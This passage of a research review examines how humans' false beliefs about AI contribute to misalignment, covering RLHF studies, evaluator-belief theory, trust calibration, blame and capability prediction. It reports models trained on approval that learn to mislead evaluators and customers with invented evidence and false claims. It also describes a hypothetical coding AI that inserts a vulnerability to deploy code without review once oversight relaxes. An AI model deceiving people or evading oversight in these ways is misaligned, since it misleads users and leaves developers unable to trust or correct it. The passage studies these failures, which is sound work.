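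Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the question-answering task, one trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. The last column of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

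| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen in training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so they had not become careless.

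Wen and colleagues presented this as something that ordinary RLHF produces by itself. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code and gives reasons to doubt that. The software had cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's response, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

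Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward, with the full passages and a newer model that reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly improved, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the other two settings or the human evaluations.

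The original researchers replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation. That is true of the people in the study, who had three minutes, but a developer would normally let the model read the passage it has to answer questions about. The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers after a model has trained on a reward that does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They are only weak evidence that this also happens when the model could earn the reward by being right.

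Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive exists, and say it has already led commercial products to mislead people, through training on feedback from users instead of hired evaluators. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to that one, using a simulated shop where customers could see only a product's price and had to ask an AI assistant about everything else. They compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When it had information that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

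The model did not seem to have become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims to customers no longer matched those beliefs. The assistant had the information it needed to be honest, so the objection to the earlier experiment does not apply here. The customers' false beliefs are mainly about the products, but a customer who takes a confident answer as a sign that the assistant knows is also wrong about the assistant. It is uncertain how far the result carries over to current models, because the experiment used a small model from 2024 in an artificial shop, and another AI classified the claims.

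Developers may not notice that mistaken feedback has damaged a reward model. Wu corrupted a growing share of the preference labels used to train reward models. The reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but the standard measure of a reward model's accuracy hardly changed over that range.

### Misjudging what the AI will be able to do

An evaluator who sees everything correctly can still give harmful feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. An evaluator watches clips of the car driving both roads without trouble, expects it to keep driving perfectly, and prefers the short road. If the trained car drives less well, it may go over the cliff.

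The usual models of preference leave no room for this mistake. One assumes that people add up the rewards they see in a clip. Another, the regret model, assumes that they judge each action by how good it would be for an agent that acts perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect agent with the one the evaluator has in mind. In their belief-based preference model, the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

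*P* = exp(*αS*₁) / (exp(*αS*₁) + exp(*αS*₂)).

*S* is the sum of the advantages of the actions in a clip, with later actions counting for less. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average in that situation, given how the evaluator expects the agent to behave afterward. The number *α* controls how consistently people choose the clip with the higher sum. If *α* is 1 and the sums differ by 2, they choose that clip about 88% of the time.

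In a simplified version of the cliff road example, the evaluator's preference depends on how well they think the car can drive. Suppose the inland road is worth 0, and the cliff road is worth +10 if the car takes a bend safely and −10 if it misses. An evaluator who thinks the car will take the bend safely 90% of the time expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and prefers the cliff road. If the trained car manages it only 40% of the time, the cliff road is worth −2. An evaluator who makes the opposite error, expecting 40% from a car that would manage 90%, sends it inland and gives up an expected 8.

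Evaluators should therefore not automatically assume the best possible driving. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one that leads people to give the feedback that produces the best policy the agent can learn from the available clips. This would mean assuming perfect behaviour if feedback were unlimited and error-free and the agent could learn anything, but it may not when the data or the agent is limited.

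### A bound on the loss

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a wrong belief can reduce the trained policy's return. Let *δ* be the difference between the value the evaluator assigns to an action in some state and the value under the ideal belief, and let *γ* be the discount factor. The trained policy's return is then at least that of the best reachable policy minus *δ*/(1 − *γ*).

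If the evaluator is off by 2 points and *γ* is 0.9, the loss is at most 2/0.1 = 20. If *γ* is 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, this bound rises to 200. These figures are for the worst case, in which the agent keeps returning to the state where the evaluator was wrong. If the evaluator is wrong about several actions, the bound uses the largest error. A refined bound weights the error by how often the agent visits the state where it occurs. If that state accounts for 5% of the agent's discounted visits, the bound of 20 falls to 1.

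The theorem covers single-step clips and evaluators who choose without random error. It also assumes an agent that stores a separate choice for each state and follows every preference. The bound does not account for how correcting a neural network in one state can change its behaviour in others.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the values of actions under the ideal belief are their true values under the best reachable policy, but the definition counts any belief as ideal if it leads to the right feedback. Suppose training can teach the car to take the bend safely every time. An evaluator who expects it to succeed 51% of the time still prefers the cliff road, which is the right choice, so that belief counts as ideal. An evaluator who expects 49% prefers the inland road. With *γ* = 0.9, their estimates of the cliff road differ by only 0.36, so the bound allows a loss of 3.6, while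 the actual loss is 9. The bound holds if *δ* measures the distance from an accurate belief.

### Does an accurate belief work best?

To test the idea, Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent on a 7 × 7 grid with one goal and two cliffs. The agent had a fixed probability of making a random move instead of the one it intended. A simulated evaluator compared 100 recorded journeys, relying on a belief about this probability that could be right or wrong. The table shows the trained agent's average return, with the results for accurate beliefs in bold.

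| Evaluator assumes | Agent: 0% random moves | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% random moves | **7.92** | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | **1.47** | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

Accurate beliefs gave the highest return in three of the four columns. But when the agent moved randomly 10% of the time, the evaluator who assumed flawless control got 3.11, twice as much as the accurate evaluator. In the 30% column, the accurate evaluator's lead is small enough that the margins of error overlap.

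The returns also do not fall steadily as the belief gets worse. When the agent was flawless, an evaluator who assumed that 50% of its moves were random did better than one who assumed 30%. The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that assuming perfect behaviour is a mistake when the agent is very clumsy. When 50% of the agent's moves were random, an evaluator who assumed perfect behaviour taught it to walk too close to the cliffs.

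### Changing what evaluators believe

Dandekar and colleagues used a simulated self-driving car to test whether real people's feedback depends on such beliefs. One group watched a video in which the car obeyed the law and overtook safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of which showed legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that left less room for error, such as overtaking a slow car, and the other showed more cautious driving.

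Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. Dandekar and colleagues removed a few at random to make the groups equal, which left 46 in each. They averaged each person's answers, including only those given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we paired people at random from the two groups, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one.

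Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (*p* = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for the safe drive). The study therefore shows that two opposite videos can lead people to give different answers, but not that either video changes what people would have said without it. Dandekar and colleagues excluded less confident answers because, in their experience, these often come from people who are rushing. But the videos may also have affected which answers people felt confident about, and the analysis cannot separate that effect from a change in preference.

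It is also unclear how much of the effect came from beliefs about this particular car. Participants wrote down which skills the car still needed, and GPT-4 rated the comments from the group that saw the crash as expressing more concern about safety. This suggests that their view of the car had changed, but a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, and the comments don't rule that out. Nobody trained a car on the answers, so the study doesn't show which group's feedback would have produced the better driver.

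Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about an AI's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour at intervals during training. This would correct evaluators' beliefs before they give feedback, whereas Lang and Forré's method leaves the beliefs alone and corrects how the feedback is interpreted. But the feedback should suit the agent as it will be after training. Clips of a half-trained self-driving car could make people too cautious about the finished one, unless they also learn how much it is likely to improve.

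A developer who can change people's feedback with a video can also use one to get the feedback they want. Dandekar and colleagues call calibration truthful if it shows people a representative, unfiltered sample of what the AI currently does, including its failures. Hiding the failures to steer people towards a preferred answer is manipulation, and it also makes their feedback less reliable. By that standard, the two videos in the driving study could not both have been truthful descriptions of one car. A developer who follows the recommendation would have to pick clips at random instead of choosing them for their effect.

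## Whether a mistaken human belief is a separate kind of misalignment

Mechergui and Sreedharan consider mistaken expectations about an agent a foundational cause of misalignment. They define a misaligned request only by its results, so the request for tea is misaligned if the household robot makes poor tea, whatever the robot was trying to do. Other researchers use "misalignment" only for a fault in the AI, and some of them would call the robot aligned even if the tea was bad.

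### Results or motives

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This is often called intent alignment. An assistant who buys apples because they think their employer likes apples is aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. Knowing more about the employer would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. An aligned assistant would also consider whether the choice matters enough to justify the annoyance of asking first.

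Christiano's examples are mistakes that an assistant makes about a person. The same reasoning covers mistakes that a person makes about an assistant, since these don't change what the assistant is trying to do either. But an agent can still be misaligned when its supervisor is mistaken. The supervisor who confuses two switches rewards the agent for pressing the wrong one. An agent that presses it because the supervisor seems to want that is aligned but misinformed. An agent that maximises its reward is not trying to do what the supervisor wants, and would press the switch even if it knew about the confusion.

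Christiano prefers the narrow definition because a broader one includes problems that are less urgent and probably need different techniques. The point about techniques applies here, since teaching a supervisor which switch is which has little in common with changing an agent's motives. But he accepts that a broader definition is defensible, and mainly wants the problem of motives to have its own name.

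*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misalignment differently, as occurring when an AI causes harm that its developers did not intend, for reasons that lie in the AI or its training and that the AI could in principle predict. If the reason lies in surroundings the AI knows nothing about, the paper calls the harm a mistake. It gives the example of an AI that jokes about death with a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

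A human's false belief can fall on either side of this line. The evaluators who wrongly thought a robot hand was gripping an object gave bad training feedback, which Shah and colleagues count as a source of misalignment. A user who misjudges the finished system is usually part of its surroundings, like the funeral. Grigorev's lost database is harder to classify, because the agent had unpacked the file that listed the live site and Grigorev had told it to leave that site alone. If the agent could have predicted the loss from this, the loss was more than a mistake as Shah and colleagues use the term.

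The broadest view comes from *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), which divides alignment into aligning AI to humans and aligning humans to AI. The second part includes helping people understand, criticise and adapt to AI, so correcting a user's false belief about the AI counts as alignment work under this definition.

### Whose error is a surprise?

Alignment researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an AI learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations. The agent that ran to the coin's old location is a common example. Soares (2023) objects in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* that the term combines two different failures and is misleading for both.

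Soares imagines two AIs that spend their training telling people jokes, buying them flowers and listening to their troubles. The first cares about making people happy, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks everyone in cells and drugs them with opiates. The second has a mixture of other goals, such as obtaining energy and memory, which together happened to produce kind behaviour during training. With more power, it pursues those goals in ways that have little to do with happiness.

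Soares compares the second AI to primates that evolution selected for passing on their genes, but that later invented condoms. The primates had never been pursuing a concept of genetic fitness, so they did not extend one wrongly. The first AI needs a better concept of happiness, while the second needs to care about one particular concept at all. A smarter AI will probably understand what we mean by happiness, but it may still not pursue it. Soares worries that people who confuse the two problems will treat that understanding as a reason to dismiss both.

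The post suggests that when an AI surprises its developers, the error may lie in their prediction, though the post is not about users' beliefs. If the second AI was pursuing the same things all along, its goals did not go wrong on the day it surprised them. Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that the "mis" in "misgeneralization" expresses the programmer's point of view, as when a programmer complains that the software did the wrong thing. Another reader proposed "malgeneralization" for a result that is unwelcome without being incorrect. A third defended the original word, saying it refers to the goal an observer ascribes to a system in order to predict it. But that goal is part of the human's model of the AI, so this defence also places the error with the observer.

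Still, an error in predicting an AI is different from a fault that makes it harmful. If the developers had understood the second AI from the start, it would not have surprised them, but it also would not have made people happy.

### Trust without values

Human factors researchers would describe many of the same events as a mismatch between people's trust and a system's capabilities. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for measuring trust during use, subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust and compares the difference with a chosen threshold. In a made-up example with a threshold of 0.2, someone whose trust is 0.9 trusts a system rated 0.6 too much, because the difference is 0.3.

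The subtraction leaves out what the system is trying to achieve. If a system sabotages its users and they rightly distrust it, the difference can be zero, which counts as perfect calibration. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) list trust miscalibration and goal misalignment as separate risks, although they expect each risk to make others worse. Some research on trust does consider values. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) notes that theories of trust between people include benevolence and integrity as well as ability, but finds that the first two fit software poorly. Benevolence and integrity fit better when the worry is that an AI may be pursuing a goal of its own.

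Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to treating trust calibration as a form of alignment. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but distance may not have been what mattered most. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration is useful when the options and aims are settled in advance, but that in many real decisions they are not.

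### Correcting the belief and leaving the AI alone

A more practical approach is to ask whether the bad outcome would have improved if the person had held a true belief about the AI and the AI had stayed exactly the same. Lawyers use a similar test to find a "but-for" cause, without which the harm would not have happened. Dragan applies the idea in passing to the AI that hacks a restaurant's booking system, noting that a user who knew about the hacking would not have approved.

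The test needs a demanding standard of improvement, because someone who knew exactly what an AI was about to do could prevent most harm by switching it off. If avoiding harm were enough, almost any failure would count as the result of a mistaken belief. It is more informative to ask whether the person, with accurate beliefs, would have got what they wanted from the AI.

| Case | False belief | What the person does once corrected | Result with the same AI |
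|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped switches | Switch A leads to safety | Rewards pressing switch B | The agent ends up safe |
| Deceptive coding model | It is trying to write good code | Withholds permissions | Less harm, but still no good code |
| Vague request, owner misjudges the robot | It will choose good tea leaves | Asks for good leaves | Good tea, if the robot can reach the leaves |
| Vague request, owner forgets to mention the leaves | None | Makes the same request | Poor tea |
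| Driver looks away, trusting the car | It will stop by itself | Watches the road | The driver can brake in time |
| Driver looks away, knowing the risk | None | Looks away anyway | The car crashes |

Mechergui and Sreedharan illustrate their Theorem 1 with a supervisor who is confused about which switch is which. This is the clearest case of a mistaken belief, and correcting the belief is enough to reach safety. But an agent that knew about the confusion could also have reached safety, so the fact that correcting the belief works does not show that the belief was the only cause.

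The deceptive model comes from Shah and colleagues, who imagine an AI that writes code and earns a reward whenever the company deploys one of its changes. It learns to get changes deployed rather than to write good code. When the developers trust it enough to relax their oversight, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. If the developers knew its goal, they would restrict it and be safer as long as the restrictions held, but they would still have to change the AI to get good code. Correcting the developers' belief is also harder to sustain than in the first case, because this AI benefits from keeping their trust, whereas a switch does nothing to keep a supervisor confused.

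The two tea requests use the same words and lead to the same poor tea. The test separates them in theory, but in practice it may be hard to tell whether the owner misjudged the robot or forgot. If the robot said which leaves it was going to use, it would correct the owner who misjudged it and remind the one who forgot.

The example of the inattentive driver resembles a real case. In Florida in 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs supervision, bent down to pick up a phone. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports that the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car, killing a 22-year-old woman. Whether a false belief caused the crash depends on why the driver felt able to look away, because an accurate belief helps only a driver who would act on it.

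### When the AI creates the false belief

The test is less decisive when the AI has misled the person. In Dragan's restaurant case, if someone corrects the user before they give a thumbs-up, training no longer rewards the hacking. If the correction comes after training, the AI has already learned to hack, and the user can only stop using it or retrain it. The false belief helped to produce a misaligned AI, which can then produce more false beliefs, because training on approval rewards making a good impression.

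Dragan also describes an AI that cannot get a table at the restaurant the user wants, so it persuades the user to want a different one. The user gets a table there and is satisfied. Correcting the user's belief about what the AI did may not settle whether the outcome was bad, because the outcome was good by the user's new preference and bad by the old one. Benk and Sokol see the same difficulty in trust calibration. An AI that changes people's beliefs, preferences or goals also changes the standard by which they judge it.

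A mistaken human belief is better understood as a cause of misalignment than as a separate kind. It can lead a person to give a bad instruction to an AI with good motives, or to train bad motives into an AI. Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition of misalignment covers both cases. Christiano's covers only the second, as Shah and colleagues' usually does. These researchers could still agree on what happened in a given case and what would have prevented it.

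### Who is to blame

The most serious objection to attributing failures to the human's model of the AI is that it shifts blame from developers to users. Ahmed and colleagues cite research in which people working with AI already took a disproportionate share of blame for failures but shared the credit for successes.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) suggests that blame depends on who appears in the story. In one experiment, 50 people were told about a user who asked an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. A later version added a developer who had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Ratings of the AI hardly changed. Ratings of the user fell significantly, although in this version the user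 also left the AI unsupervised. An explanation that mentions only the user's beliefs could therefore make the user seem more blameworthy. However, the experiments used fictional stories and did not test such explanations directly.

The reply is that developers shape what users believe by choosing a product's name, advertising it and deciding what it shows people while it works. The counterfactual test identifies a belief that needed correcting, but it does not imply that the user should have corrected it. A developer can often correct it for every customer at once.

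Courts have begun to consider this in cases about Tesla. In August 2025, a Florida jury found the company 33% responsible for a fatal crash, and the award against it, now under appeal, was about $243 million. We can't tell from the percentage how much weight the jury gave to what the driver believed. Days after the verdict, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, posted that the cars "can drive themselves", according to Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025). In a California case over another fatal crash, a judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. Tesla settled before a jury could decide the case, as Ifeng (2026) reported in September. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* describes an attempt by other drivers to sue as a group over what Tesla told customers.

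*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers who encourage people to rely on an AI assistant have duties to them beyond the terms of service, including a duty to watch for harms that build up too gradually for users to notice. The paper acknowledges that closer observation also gives developers more power over users.

Leaving beliefs out of the explanation can also excuse developers from responsibility. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) sorts 378 cases of tasks involving misaligned AI by whether developers had deliberately designed a trait that workers did not want. It finds developers possibly responsible in 293 cases and not in the other 85. This rule compares what workers and developers wanted and ignores what workers had been led to believe. If both wanted the same trait, the rule would clear a developer who had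 exaggerated what the AI could do.

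## Beliefs about what an AI can do

People deciding whether to give an AI a task rarely have test results for that task, so they usually extrapolate from a few other things they have seen it do. A business owner who likes an AI's meeting summaries has to guess whether it would also answer customers' emails well. Wrong guesses can leave people worse off than having no AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, cite an experiment in which access to GPT-4 made consultants less productive when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities.

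In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how a person's belief that a model will get one question right changes after the person sees it answer another.

### When a better model does worse

Developers usually compare models on a fixed set of questions. On such a set, a model that can answer every question its rival can, and more, never scores lower. Vafa and colleagues show that it can score lower when people choose the questions, because they may choose different ones for each model.

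In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user tries both, correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly concludes that the second can do any mathematics. If the user has 100 questions of each kind, they give the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. They give the second model all 300, and it gets the 100 single-variable calculus questions wrong.

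The second model has the higher error rate, but it gives 100 more right answers than the first. It is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That is likely for medical advice, and less likely for ideas that the user will sift through anyway.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that a better model can do worse than a weaker one, depending on how questions are chosen for each. This holds for any two models where the better one can answer everything the weaker one can, as long as the better one makes some mistakes and the weaker one gets something right. The proof works by giving the better model a question it can't answer and the weaker model a question it can, so it shows only that a reversal is possible. How often reversals happen depends on how people actually generalise.

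### What one answer tells people

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments in an online survey. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests for language models and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

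Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's beliefs. A right answer about a television sitcom, for instance, is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used mostly those. BERT became fairly good at this, which shows that people's guesses about AI are regular enough to predict, though they may be wrong. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT could tell which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula that used only whether the first answer was right.

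People are more likely to revise their beliefs about what an AI can do after it gives a wrong answer than after it gives a right one. According to the fitted BERT model, the chances are 46% and 32%. For example, people tend to expect less of an AI in chemistry after it gets a basic question about colour wrong, but they don't expect more of it after it gets the question right. One participant explained a revision by writing that the AI "had a problem with an easy question".

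Judging from one answer how well someone will do on similar questions works well for people but less well for language models. A version of Meta's Llama 2 correctly worked out which position a football player called Claire held after a series of swaps. Participants who saw this answer became more confident that the model would solve a nearly identical puzzle about her teammate Alice, but it failed. In a small side experiment with chemistry and logic questions, participants' confidence matched other people's accuracy better than it matched that of language models.

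### Capable models and costly mistakes

Vafa and colleagues then measured how well eight models fit people's expectations. Let *b* be a person's belief that a model will answer a question correctly. The score for that question is *b* if the model gets it right and *α*(1 − *b*) if the model gets it wrong, so the score is higher when people are confident in right answers and doubtful of wrong ones. *α* is the harm from using a model that fails, divided by the harm from not using one that would have succeeded. With *α* = 1, it makes sense to use a model that is more than 50% likely to succeed. With *α* = 99, the threshold is 99%. They rescaled the total so that a perfect score is 1.

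| Confidence required before use | GPT-4's score | Best score among the other seven | GPT-4's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 1st |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 1st |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 | Joint 5th |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 | 8th |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, did best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

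The evidence for this is thin. The gap between first and last place at 99% is only 0.013, and each score comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At that threshold, the score also depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, regardless of how many there are. GPT-4's last place means that people would have given it roughly a 63% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, compared with about 61% for Alpaca, a much weaker model that came first. Someone who required 99% confidence before using a model would rarely have used either.

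These beliefs are also estimates from the fitted BERT model, and nobody in the survey decided whether to use GPT-4. The comparison does support the more modest conclusion that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than the weaker models, but people were no better at guessing where it would make them.

### Hard for people, hard for AI

AI systems can speak dozens of languages and still miscount the letters in a common word. Researchers call this uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do the "jagged frontier". *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to systems that fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this unevenness misleads people because of "human projection", the assumption that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI.

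The explanation starts with how people judge each other. A teacher might assume that each pupil has a level of ability and each problem a level of difficulty. Suppose a strong pupil fails 2% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while a weak pupil fails 20% and 90% (invented numbers). The weak pupil is ten times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem, but less than twice as likely to fail a hard one. The teacher therefore learns much more about a pupil's ability from a failure on an easy problem than from a failure on a hard one. With successes, the teacher learns more from hard problems, because the strong pupil is five times as likely as the weak one to solve a hard problem but only slightly more likely to solve an easy one.

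This reasoning is sound for pupils, but it fails for an AI if the problems that people find hard are no harder for the AI than the rest. Dreyfuss and Raux found such a case in 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured how hard each problem was for people by the share of online participants who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found them.

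They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 to predict those of a random person. The participants first tried each problem themselves. On average, they gave ChatGPT around a 90% chance of answering correctly on the problems that people found easiest and 65% on the hardest. They overestimated it on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones. They also expected difficulty to lower a person's accuracy about twice as much as ChatGPT's.

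People who saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem changed their predictions for another much as they would for a pupil. The estimates imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised their confidence by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

These participants had little to go on except how hard the problems were for humans. Human difficulty may be a sensible first guess for someone who has never tested an AI, and it may be a good one for many tasks, but it was a poor guide to this model's performance on these problems. Dreyfuss and Raux cite research from 2024 in which the tasks that were hard for AI agents still differed from those that were hard for people, though they do not present the old ChatGPT as typical of later systems.

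### Why all-or-nothing use loses

If people think an AI has a single level of ability, they will tend to use it for everything or for nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of problems from the same test. People solved 78% of the easier set and 23% of the harder set, while the AI solved 66% of each. For each set, participants chose who would solve ten problems.

| Easier problems | Harder problems | Expected number solved out of 20 |
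|---|---|---|
| People | AI | 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 |
| AI | AI | 6.6 + 6.6 = 13.2 |
| People | People | 7.8 + 2.3 = 10.1 |
| AI | People | 6.6 + 2.3 = 8.9 |

The best choice is to give each set of problems to whoever is better at it. Suppose someone fully projects human difficulty onto the AI and uses it only for the harder problems. They see it succeed 66% of the time where people succeed 23% of the time, and conclude that it is more able than people and so must also be better at the easier problems. They then hand those over too, and an average of 1.2 fewer problems get solved.

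Dreyfuss and Raux prove that for such a person, splitting work between people and AI is never stable, even when it would be best. Using no AI is always stable, because someone who never uses it never sees evidence that would change their mind. In this case, using no AI means 4.3 fewer problems are solved.

Before making the choice, each participant worked through 60 problems, 30 from each set. For each problem, they picked either a random person or the AI and saw whether their pick succeeded. Half the participants saw an AI called Morgan, with a human-like logo and answers that appeared to be typed. For the rest, Dreyfuss and Raux described the same AI as a "black box" and removed all its human-like features, because they expected participants to project less onto a less human-like AI.

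Of the 59 people who dealt with Morgan, 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the 58 who dealt with the black box. The share who made the best choice was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* = 0.016 and *p* = 0.046).

Someone could choose the AI for every problem without projecting. A person who tried both options on 15 easier problems each would have about a 30% chance of seeing, just by luck, the AI do at least as well as people. The stakes were also low. If the bonus of up to $2 was spread evenly over the 20 problems, using the AI for all of them cost about 12 cents. The evidence for projection is the difference between the two randomly assigned groups, since luck and low stakes affected both.

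The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which could make them use it less for any purpose. But the difference in all-AI choices remained after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for those expectations. People who thought Morgan was good at one set also tended to think it was good at the other. By the end of the experiment, this link had disappeared among those who dealt with the black box.

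The evidence is weaker that a plain description leads to better decisions. In an earlier, larger sample of 309 people, the black-box group was also less likely to choose the AI for everything, but was no more likely to make the best choice. Many participants had misjudged how hard people would find each set. Dreyfuss and Raux then labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" and repeated the experiment, which produced the results above. The evidence for better decisions therefore comes only from 117 people who also had a clear hint about difficulty.

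### Mistakes that no person would make

Projection can also affect how people react to a strange mistake. The parenting advice website ParentData.org has a chatbot, Dewey, that matches each question to a stock of answers checked by people. It typically errs by giving a good answer to a different question. Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations for pairs of equally useless answers to the same question, where one misunderstanding was easier to forgive. For example, when users asked for the best brand of car seat, Dewey told one user where in the car to install a seat and told another about brands of baby food.

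The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from Dewey, followed by two useless ones. For some participants, both useless answers were understandable mistakes, and for the others, both were strange. The strange mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of articles. Among those who saw strange mistakes, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the strange-mistake group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the understandable-mistake group (about 15) had used it.

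Both groups judged the same chatbot, Dewey, so its accuracy can't explain the difference in their judgments. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that users reject a good system because its mistakes are unlike a person's. But a parent who doesn't know how Dewey works might reasonably take a strange mistake as a bad sign. An understandable mistake may also do more harm than a strange one, because a user is more likely to overlook it.

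Anthis and colleagues did not find the same effect on use. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.161).

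This is evidence against a strong effect of projection on use, but not necessarily against one on beliefs. Errors on simple diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on complex ones did (*p* = 0.036). The average bid may also fail to reflect some learning. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, which could leave their average unchanged.

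Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an uneven AI if its pattern of errors is easy to see. Nobody is confused, for example, that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. In their experiment, errors on simple diagrams were about as easy to notice as errors on complex ones. In an exploratory analysis, errors on simple diagrams put off mainly people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, and only when there were five errors, which fits this idea. They propose testing errors with a less obvious cause, such as an unusual character in a label.

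### One AI for several tasks

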